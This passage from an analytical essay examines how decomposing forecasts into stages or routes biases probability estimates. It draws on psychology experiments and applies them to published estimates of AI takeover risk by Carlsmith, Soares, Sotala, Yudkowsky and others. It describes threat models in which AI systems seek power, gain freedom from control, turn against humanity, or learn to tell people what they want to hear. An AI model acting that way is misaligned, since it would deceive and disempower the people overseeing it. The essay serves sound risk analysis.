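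Finally, the forecaster may add overlapping routes as if they were separate. Adding 63% for the coast road and 54% for the hill road gives 117%, which is obviously wrong, but the mistake is harder to see when the total stays below 100%. It can also happen when one route appears under two names. If Nadia's friend lists "the coast road" and "the road past the harbour" without realising they are the same road, and the forecaster treats them as independent, the estimate becomes 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4), or 86.8%, although Nadia has no new way to get there.

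Counting routes that don't work and adding overlaps can turn a long list of routes into the opposite of a multiple-stage fallacy. "Reverse multiple-stage fallacy" is a good name for the result. Someone lists many ways in which an outcome could happen, gives each a probability that is a little too high, and combines them into a total that is much too high. Each probability may look modest, so the argument can seem cautious:

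| Number of supposed routes | Simple sum at 5% each | At least one, if independent, at 5% each | At least one, if independent, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 250% | 92.3% | 39.5% |

Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance by intuition. But with 20 supposed routes to an outcome, the outcome looks likely if each route gets 5% and unlikely if each gets 1%.

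The two fallacies also share a mathematical cause. An outcome fails to happen only if every route to it fails, and that is a conjunction. By the chain rule,

P(no route succeeds) = P(R₁ fails) × P(R₂ fails | R₁ fails) × P(R₃ fails | R₁ and R₂ fail) × …

If the routes share causes, treating them as independent makes this product too low, just as it does for a series of successes.

People seldom write out such a calculation, since there may be too many possible routes to list. They may instead call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that the outcome could happen in any of several ways, as in some arguments about AI takeover. The overestimate is then harder to find, because there are no individual numbers to check.

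A disjunctive argument can be correct with many routes, just as a product can be correct with many stages. Nadia has two roads, and leaving one out would make her estimate too low. A forecaster can also miss routes she has never thought of. She can include "some other way" as a final item, but she should estimate it only for cases where all the listed routes have failed. For Nadia, those cases include every day when she leaves too late. Any other way that still starts with leaving by 11:00 can add at most 10.8 percentage points, the probability that she leaves on time and finds both roads closed.

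## What experiments show about estimating by parts

Psychologists call estimating the parts of a quantity or probability and combining them decomposition. Estimating an outcome from its key steps is one example. It helps only if the errors in the separate guesses combine to produce a smaller error than a single guess would have had.

### Bets on seven draws

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of such events. Three of the bets involved drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble going back into the bag before the next draw:

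| Bet | Share of red marbles in the bag | Calculation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on a single draw | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Red on all seven draws | 90% | 0.9⁷ | 47.8% |
| Red at least once in seven draws | 10% | 1 − 0.9⁷ | 52.2% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, which is the reverse of the correct order. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a series stay too close to the probability of its parts. A 90% chance of red on each draw makes seven reds in a row look likely, and a 10% chance on each draw makes even one red in seven look unlikely.

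The choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Each of the three chances is only about two percentage points from the next, so even a person who put the chance of seven reds in a row at 51% would choose wrongly.

This result is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes a series look too unlikely, because people choosing between these bets judged the whole series by intuition instead of multiplying guesses for each event. The same person can make both errors. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95% chance given the earlier ones, so the plan has a 59.9% chance. Someone might look at these likely steps and guess 85% for the whole plan. If she then estimates each step at 85%, the product is 19.7%.

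When every step in a sequence is likely, a forecaster who checks the product of the steps' probabilities against her direct guess for the whole sequence should expect the guess to be higher, even if the product is right.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

People also make mistakes when they estimate how often something happens from a list of its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

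Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches missing. They should have put the missing problems under "other", so that it equalled the total that people with the full diagram gave to those three branches and "other" together. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how far short they fell:

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share that "other" should have had |
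|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. That is a little harsh, because the students who saw the same diagram as the mechanics moved only about 16% of the missing share to "other", while the mechanics moved about 41%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 saw the shorter one, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

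In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged cars less likely to fail to start for any reason. Leaving routes to an outcome off a list can therefore lower the estimate for that outcome, as well as the share given to "other".

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when it appeared as two separate branches. People's guesses therefore change with how the list is divided, whereas an engineer can draw a fault tree in several ways and still get the same minimal cut sets.

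In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the low estimates of "other". People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which causes belong under which branch (ambiguity), or may trust that the diagram already shows the important ones (credibility). If trust is the main reason, the experiment makes people look worse at estimating than they are, since they can usually assume that a diagram of car trouble includes the common kinds. However, the instructions said that the categories probably didn't cover everything, and a mechanic should remember starter motor failures without a diagram.

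### Why separate estimates can add up to more than 100%

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose, as a general explanation of such results, that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death in an accident" means the same as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer description reminds people of more ways to die.

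In the theory, each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability that A is true, when the only alternative is B, is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Tversky and Koehler found that people thought an event more probable when the possibilities within it were spelled out, and less probable when the alternatives were. For example, suppose someone's support is 20 for an accident and 80 for all other causes of death, so she gives an accident a probability of 20%. If listing kinds of accident raises its support to 30, her estimate rises to 30/110, or 27%. If listing diseases and other causes instead raises their support to 120, her estimate for an accident falls to 20/140, or 14%.

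With only two possibilities, the judged probabilities add up to 100%, but with three or more, the total can be higher. Suppose three candidates are running for mayor, and a voter assigns a support of 10 to each one winning. When she considers Anna, she thinks of the other two together as "someone else", and she gives this vaguer description a support of 15 instead of 20. She therefore estimates Anna's chance as 10/(10 + 15), or 40%. If she does the same for the other two candidates, her three estimates add up to 120%.

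Experts can make the same error with scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which political experts divided a country's possible futures into more detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for these scenarios added up to more than 100%. Some of those probabilities must have been too high, but the total doesn't show which ones.

Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on the conjunction fallacy, people made fewer errors when they counted men in a health survey. But frequencies don't remove the problem, since the participants who misjudged the missing causes of car trouble were estimating failures out of 100.

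### When multiplying parts improves an estimate

Researchers have also compared estimates by parts with known answers. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an early experiment with 151 people, in which estimating by parts improved people's judgments, especially when they knew little about the subject.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that this was true only for some kinds of problem. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and gave them ten quantities to estimate. Some people guessed each quantity directly, and others estimated several parts, which the researchers multiplied. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 2 means an estimate of twice or half the correct answer:

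| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct guesses | Error of estimates by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
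| Pairs of athletic shoes made each year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents each year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made each year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide each year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

MacGregor and Armstrong found that estimating by parts gave smaller errors for five of six very large quantities, but larger errors for three of four smaller ones. For the six very large quantities, the typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. They had also reanalysed two earlier studies and found that estimating by parts helped with all nine problems involving extreme and uncertain quantities. They conclude that the method helps when a quantity is both extreme and uncertain, and that it is risky otherwise.

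Very large numbers are hard to judge, even for researchers. The 1975 article reported that people had sent 66.5 billion cards to a Philadelphia radio station. The correct number was 66.5 million, but nobody noticed the misprint, and other papers repeated it. Dividing by the US population would have exposed the mistake, since the result is more than 300 cards per person.

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the six large quantities in their own experiment as about 20-fold, a figure they reached by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing each direct estimate's error factor by that of the matching estimate by parts gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only the results for area, car accidents and wheat were clear enough to rule out chance with much confidence. The evidence that decomposition does harm comes mostly from the question about Argentine immigrants,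 but decomposition clearly improved the estimates for the coin.

Estimating by parts did badly on the immigrant question because the parts were no easier to estimate than the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong also warn that errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. By the same arithmetic, the product of ten parts is more than six times the true value if each part is 20% too high, and about a ninth of the true value if each is 20% too low.

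Nothing in the experiment suggests that multiplying parts usually makes an estimate too low. The published ranges show that at least three quarters of the direct guesses were too low for four of the ten quantities, and at least three quarters of the estimates by parts were too high for three. No quantity had at least three quarters of its direct guesses too high or at least three quarters of its estimates by parts too low. However, the parts were mostly populations and rates. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the errors could be different when a forecast is made by multiplying them.

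MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking several people to estimate both the whole and the parts, and using decomposition only if people agree more closely on the parts. This test is probably the most useful result for a forecaster. Kaufman's passengers on the bus from New York could have tried it with cryonics. If they disagreed as much about whether freezing preserves the brain as about the chance of revival, dividing the problem would help them discuss it but might not improve their answers.

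### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Yudkowsky's explanation for low products relies partly on people avoiding extreme probabilities. Slovic and colleagues describe evidence for and against this.

In studies of 41 causes of death, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Botulism killed about 2 people a year in the United States, but the average estimate was 183. Heart disease killed 738,000, but the average estimate was 23,599. A forecaster who judges the steps of a plan in a similar way will underestimate the probability of the nearly certain ones.

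But people are also willing to give extreme odds when they shouldn't. In another experiment, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which mean a probability of about 99%, they were right only 73% of the time. At a million to one, they were right 90% of the time. In other studies, the researchers offered people a bet based on their stated odds. Most were eager to play, but their overconfidence cost them a lot of money, which the researchers gave back afterwards.

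Multiplying magnifies the difference. Ten steps with a 99% chance each give 90%, while ten with a 73% chance each give 4.3%. Someone who has read about the multiple-stage fallacy and raises all her probabilities to 99% could therefore get an estimate that is much too high. The questions about causes of death may make this danger look larger than it is, because some of them are easy to get wrong with confidence. For example, 30% of the participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, probably because murders are easier to remember.

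### Conditional trees

Breaking a question into parts can also help a forecaster find out what would change her mind. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and threats to humanity's survival, along with three superforecasters, who are generalists with very good forecasting records. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

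McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how they turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how the probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. For any event E, these numbers should satisfy

P(outcome) = P(E) × P(outcome|E) + P(not E) × P(outcome|not E).

A forecaster who only multiplies a list of steps leaves out the second half of this formula, so she assumes that the outcome can't happen without E. For Nadia's journey to the wedding, E is the coast road being open, which has a probability of 0.7. If it is open, she has a 0.9 chance of arriving in time. If it is closed, she can still take the hill road, which gives her a 0.54 chance. The total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.54, or 79.2%, the same as before. Asking what happens if the coast road is closed makes the forecaster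 consider the hill road.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a forecaster expected to learn from the answer. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot, so one that almost certainly won't happen scores poorly even if it would change the estimate drastically. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, theirs were about nine times as informative on average.

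Interviews that ask directly for informative events should have an advantage over websites that choose questions for other reasons. The scores also depend on what eight people expect to learn, and nobody will know for years whether they change their minds as they predicted. The study therefore supports using conditional trees to choose questions, but doesn't show that they make the final estimate more accurate.

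### Ten necessary steps or ten possible routes

These experiments suggest that if a forecaster lists ten steps that a plan needs, and most of them look likely, her first guess for the whole plan will probably be too high, as guesses were for drawing seven red marbles in a row. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is likely to lower her estimate. Thinking about how each step could fail is likely to lower it further, because spelling out the alternatives to success makes success seem less probable.

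Part of that fall is a useful correction. The product will be too low if she is reluctant to give high probabilities to steps that deserve them, or ignores what the earlier successes would tell her. Overconfidence about the steps, like people's overconfidence about causes of death, will make it too high. The experiments don't show which of these errors is more common in real forecasts, so they can't support a general rule that products of many stages are too low.

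If the same forecaster lists ten possible routes to an outcome, her guess before listing them will probably have been too low, as guesses were for drawing at least one red marble in seven draws. Listing the routes will raise her estimate. Estimating each one separately will probably raise it too far, and dividing one route into two may raise it further still. She is also likely to give too little probability to routes that aren't on her list. Her total is therefore more likely to be too high than too low if the list is nearly complete, but it could be too low if the list is short and misses several good routes.

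One remedy, suggested by support theory, is to spell out success and failure in equal detail. In the earlier example, listing kinds of accident raised the support for an accident from 20 to 30, and listing other causes raised their support from 80 to 120. If she reads both lists, her estimate for an accident is 30/150, or 20%, as it was at the start. Real lists won't balance so neatly, but a forecaster who has listed ten ways for a plan to fail should at least spend some time listing ways for it to succeed.

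She can also average her direct guess and her estimate by parts. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier study in which people with two estimates of the same quantity usually settled on a number between them. In the ten-step plan with a true probability of 59.9%, the direct guess was 85% and the product was 19.7%. Their average, 52%, is much closer to the true probability than either estimate. The average can be closer than both only when one estimate is too high and the other is too low.

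Some AI forecasting systems also combine methods. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes one that produces forecasts from a research paper in 13 stages, which include splitting a question into parts, analysing their probabilities and reconciling the results of several methods. Testing whether the splitting helps would require running such a system with and without that step on the same questions.

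### Comparing multi-stage forecasts with outcomes

The experiments on bets, fault trees and quantities cannot settle whether multi-stage forecasts tend to be too low in practice. Bar-Hillel compared people's choices with known chances, Fischhoff and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, and MacGregor and Armstrong used facts from almanacs. A direct test would take many forecasts of future events that give a probability for every stage, multiply the probabilities in each forecast, and compare the products with what happened.

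Such a test would need a large sample. If 1,000 independent forecasts each had a product of 2%, about 20 of the outcomes should happen if the products are accurate. If 40 happened, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the products would probably be about half as high as they should be.

Large samples of forecasting questions are becoming easier to collect. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used web-searching AI agents to write 1,499 questions and to find the answers several months later. A similar system could write questions about each stage of a longer sequence, although many sequences take years to finish.

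The late stages, where Yudkowsky suspects forecasters go wrong, would still be the hardest to test, because only sequences that pass the earlier stages provide evidence about them. If 1,499 forecasts each had six stages, and half of the remaining sequences failed at each stage, only about 47 would reach the sixth.

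## Premises and routes in arguments about AI takeover

Some researchers fear an AI takeover, in which people build AI systems more capable than themselves, fail to give those systems the goals they intended, and permanently lose control to them. Some writers estimate the probability of takeover by listing premises that must all be true and multiplying their probabilities. Others say that takeover could happen by many routes, and that avoiding it requires many things to go right.

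### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith made the most detailed estimate of the first kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He asks how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

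He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
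| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and says he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. When he tries low and high values for each premise, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but small changes to the six probabilities would be enough to produce it, since raising their geometric mean from 61% to 68% would bring the product to 10%.

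He also discusses Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy and accepts that the errors on Yudkowsky's list could affect his own estimate. But he points out that using very few premises can hide how much an argument requires.

As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The close match with the longer version's result is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was already used to that version and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

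Most of the premises are broad enough to be key steps. The requirement of $1 trillion of damage barely narrows the scenario, because AI systems could hardly take power from all of humanity without causing that much. A reader who finds it hard to judge the fourth and fifth premises separately can merge them and estimate the probability of a complete loss of power given the first three, which is 26% on Carlsmith's numbers.

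### The reviewers' totals

Twelve reviewers of the report allowed Carlsmith to publish their comments and probabilities. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Six are 2% or lower, one is 3.5%, and five are 9% or higher.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total. He put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%, so a reluctance to use extreme probabilities can't explain his answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, were the two reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy.

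In 2023, 21 superforecasters also answered the questions for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The table compares their medians with the answers of Carlsmith and three reviewers:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 25% | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
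| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 20% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.5% | 44% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | over 77% | 1% |

Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on three premises but reached an overall probability about a tenth as high. The two used the same method, so they disagree only about when the technology will arrive, whether people could regain control, and how bad it would be if they couldn't.

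The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. These figures could differ even if everyone multiplied correctly, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of people's products. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on the sixth premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. Replacing their median for that premise with his 95% would raise their product only to 0.5%.

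### A list of things that must go right

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that the method lowered Carlsmith's answer. Giving each stage a probability of 50% yields about 1.6% with six stages and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need several things to be true. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In his view, even a minimal argument for catastrophe has to claim that advanced AI will arrive, that making it safe is hard, and that humanity will fail to make it safe. Reasonable people can doubt each of these claims for different reasons. He thinks that if one underlying cause links several premises, that cause should become a premise of its own.

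Soares also tried the test on himself. He had reached 77% with three premises. He guessed that six would give a lower total, and they gave 69%. His beliefs were the same both times and he knew about the bias, so this supports his claim that extra stages lower an estimate. But the effect was small compared with the difference between his total and Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith had also written a version in terms of survival, in which humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. Soares objected that this is the same calculation restated, so someone who gives each premise 50% gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival. He suggested separately listing the things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and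 60%, they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

A person who accepts both lists gives catastrophe a 5% chance and survival 22.5%, which leaves 72.5% unaccounted for, so at least one list must be missing some routes to its outcome. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three of Soares's conditions held. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, and was sure to survive when all three held, its overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 45.8%.

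His own list can also miss cases, such as a catastrophe in which safe systems were easy to build but someone made a mistake. He doubted that such cases make up nearly half the danger. If he is right, adding them would less than double his estimate.

### Many routes that share a premise

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's report with a later post by Soares in which any of several failures could cause a catastrophe. The entry describes both kinds of model as simplifications, since a disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

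In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) gives a probability above 90% that misaligned AI will cause ruin within our lifetimes. He lists 15 things that need to go right, grouped under the state of the world, the technical problem and the organisations that build AI. For example, a leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe, researchers need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and developers need to avoid leaking the technology.

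Soares anticipates the objection that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He also accepts that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that institutions will handle AI well, in which case each of the 15 conditions has a 98% chance. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. The probability that all 15 hold is

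0.1 × 0.98¹⁵ + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁵ = 0.074,

or 7.4%. Each condition alone has a 54.8% chance, and multiplying 15 of those as if they were independent gives 0.012%, about 600 times too low.

This means that the length of Soares's list adds little support to his conclusion, which depends mainly on a low opinion of how governments and companies will behave. It doesn't refute his 90%, because he doesn't multiply any probabilities in the post. He bases his pessimism partly on the response to COVID-19, and says that learning humanity would soon become much more competent about AI could overturn his whole argument. He also says that some conditions can replace others, since a very good technical solution might make international coordination less important.

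A commenter called titotal noticed a premise that Soares hadn't listed: that an early AI system that turned against humanity would win. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the premise by arguing that human scientific reasoning is far below what is possible. He offered AlphaGo Zero as a strong hint, though not a proof. It surpassed some 2,500 years of human knowledge of the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is limited evidence about a conflict with humanity, because Go has fixed rules and a computer can play it millions of times without building or testing anything in the physical world.

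Kaj Sotala had argued for considering many routes some years earlier. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), he described four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans, and noted that more than one could happen. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018), he complained that most discussion assumed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019), sets out alternatives for how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain the freedom to act, and when it might turn against humanity.

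These alternatives belong to different steps, and a takeover needs at least one from each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four ways for an AI to become capable enough and three ways for it to gain its freedom, making 12 combinations, and that each way has an independent 30% chance of working. There is then about a 76% chance that the AI becomes capable enough and a 66% chance that it gains its freedom, so the chance of both is about 50%. But if there is only a 20% chance that the AI's goals would lead it to turn against people, the chance of all three is about 10%. Adding more ways to gain freedom could never raise that chance above 20%.

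Yudkowsky and Soares make the many-routes argument again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story about an AI called Sable. In the book's online supplement, on a page called *Why did you pick this setup?*, they concede that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, but argue that an outcome is predictable when almost every path leads to it. They suggest other ways the story could begin. Someone might discover how to give AI a better long-term memory. Progress might stall for years until researchers find a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching its faults, until one day it can push humanity aside.

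This is the same reasoning as with three heads in a row, and it is valid if the paths do lead to disaster. Anyone can count the coin sequences, but the paths here all end in disaster only if AI has goals that conflict with human survival and enough power to pursue them. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this, and say their case depends on the book's earlier arguments for these two claims. A reader who doubts either claim will have the same doubt about every such story.

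Reviewers of the book have concentrated on these claims. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something whose pursuit would destroy humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. It also identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. Lawfare's review raises three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

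An argument can still be strong when all its routes share a premise. If that premise has a 95% probability and the routes cover nearly everything that could follow, the outcome is very likely. But the evidence has to support the premise directly.

### Simplicia's question to Doomimir

A fictional dialogue on LessWrong turns the multiple-stage objection against the pessimists. Its pessimist, Doomimir, says AI systems may seem safe while weaker than humans and become deadly once nobody can correct them. He supposes that two dozen things change between these periods. Developers might foresee three-quarters of the changes, but some of their solutions would fail on the first real attempt, and they would have no solutions for the changes they missed.

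Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy, and why a list of two dozen separate requirements is the right one. She compares it with arguing that a computer could never draw pleasing pictures because it would have to solve hands, birds, colours and composition as separate problems. Image generators work because learning about one of these helps with the others. Doomimir calls her question stupid and doesn't answer it.

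One reader, who defended the chain rule, thought that how far to trust an AI system when the stakes are high depends partly on its developers' record. There is somewhat more reason to trust it if they have a history of preventing problems before they occur, or if their kind of system doesn't produce problems when the stakes are low.

Another reader offered a technical reason to expect the 24 changes to be related. Training a neural network on one example also shifts its behaviour on examples it represents similarly. Language models also get most of their abilities by imitating human choices, so they may refrain from seizing power where people would refrain. The same reader warned that imitation would limit them to roughly human ability. The argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about systems that mostly imitate people, but less so about ones that become much more capable by other means.

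The six changes that nobody foresees matter most to Doomimir's argument. If each of the 18 solutions has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 39.7%. If each unforeseen change also has a 50% chance of being harmless, the chance that everything goes well falls to 0.6%. It stays at 39.7% if good behaviour carries over to new situations, because the unforeseen changes are then harmless. Doomimir and Simplicia therefore disagree mainly about how AI generalises from its training. Nobody could check Doomimir's list until he said which changes he has in mind.

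### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, used a staged estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes the stages in a long reply. Each is a way to avoid disaster, with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

| Way to avoid disaster | Chance that it works | Chance of disaster remaining |
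|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see near-misses and shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog calls even a 2.6% risk of extinction from misaligned AI insane, and wants the world to do much more to prevent it. He denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying he explicitly conditioned on the failure of the other stages, and adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thinks Trump would probably have passed Silver's later stages after passing the early ones, but that each step towards AI catastrophe remains doubtful even if the earlier ones happen.

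Conditioning this way is legitimate, and Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good. But he doubts that Bentham's Bulldog adjusted his numbers far enough, and he objects to the blogger's use of an "outside view" for each step. Suppose someone divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, because 99% sounds reasonable. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Choosing a reasonable-sounding number for each step in a long list can therefore make catastrophe look too likely as well as too unlikely.

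The five stages resemble the backup parts in a machine, since disaster happens only if all of them fail. A common cause could disable several. If ordinary training failed to make AI safe, that would be a sign that alignment is hard, and better methods would be less likely to work too. Yet Bentham's Bulldog gives both a 70% chance. If he lowered the last three chances to 40%, 40% and 10%, the total would be

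0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.087,

or 8.7%, more than three times his answer. He could defend his original numbers by arguing that better methods would work for different reasons, but saying that they are conditional isn't enough to show this.

Harms also lists disasters that the stages leave out. People could misuse an obedient AI, a single hostile system could threaten everyone even if most were safe, and humans could gradually lose influence to AI through competition. Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse a separate probability of 8%, so including it would bring his total to at most 10.6%.

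Much of the remaining disagreement is about the second stage. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that current AI systems are friendly and that more training of the same kind will probably keep them so. Harms thinks that no current system is truly aligned, and that rewarding an AI for pleasing people can teach it to tell them what they want to hear. If Bentham's Bulldog lowered his estimate for this stage from 70% to 10% and changed nothing else, his total would rise to 7.8%.

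### Distributions instead of single numbers

In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Froolow tried to "dissolve" much of the apparent risk. He thought that multiplying a single best guess for each premise hides how uncertain the guesses are. He collected people's probabilities for premises like Carlsmith's, treated each premise as a range, and calculated the risk for many combinations. His summary figure was 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%.

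A simpler case shows how two summaries of one calculation can differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe needs two things, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both values equally likely and independent. There are four equally likely combinations, and the risk is 1% in one of them, 9% in two and 81% in the other. The median risk is 9%. The mean is

(1% + 9% + 9% + 81%) / 4 = 25%,

which is the same as multiplying the two average chances of 50%. With six such premises, the median is 0.07% and the mean is 1.6%. A low factor anywhere makes the product small, so most combinations have a low risk, but the few with only high factors pull up the mean.

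Replacing single numbers with distributions doesn't by itself lower the mean. The mean of the product equals the product of the means if the factors are independent, and is higher if they tend to be high together. In the two-premise example, if the chances were equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the mean risk would be 41%.

The mean is the right summary for someone who wants the probability of a catastrophe. A commenter on the essay illustrated this with a bet that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance is 25%, so a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 gains $5 on average. Froolow had used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9% here. Someone using that figure would expect to lose money and refuse a good bet.

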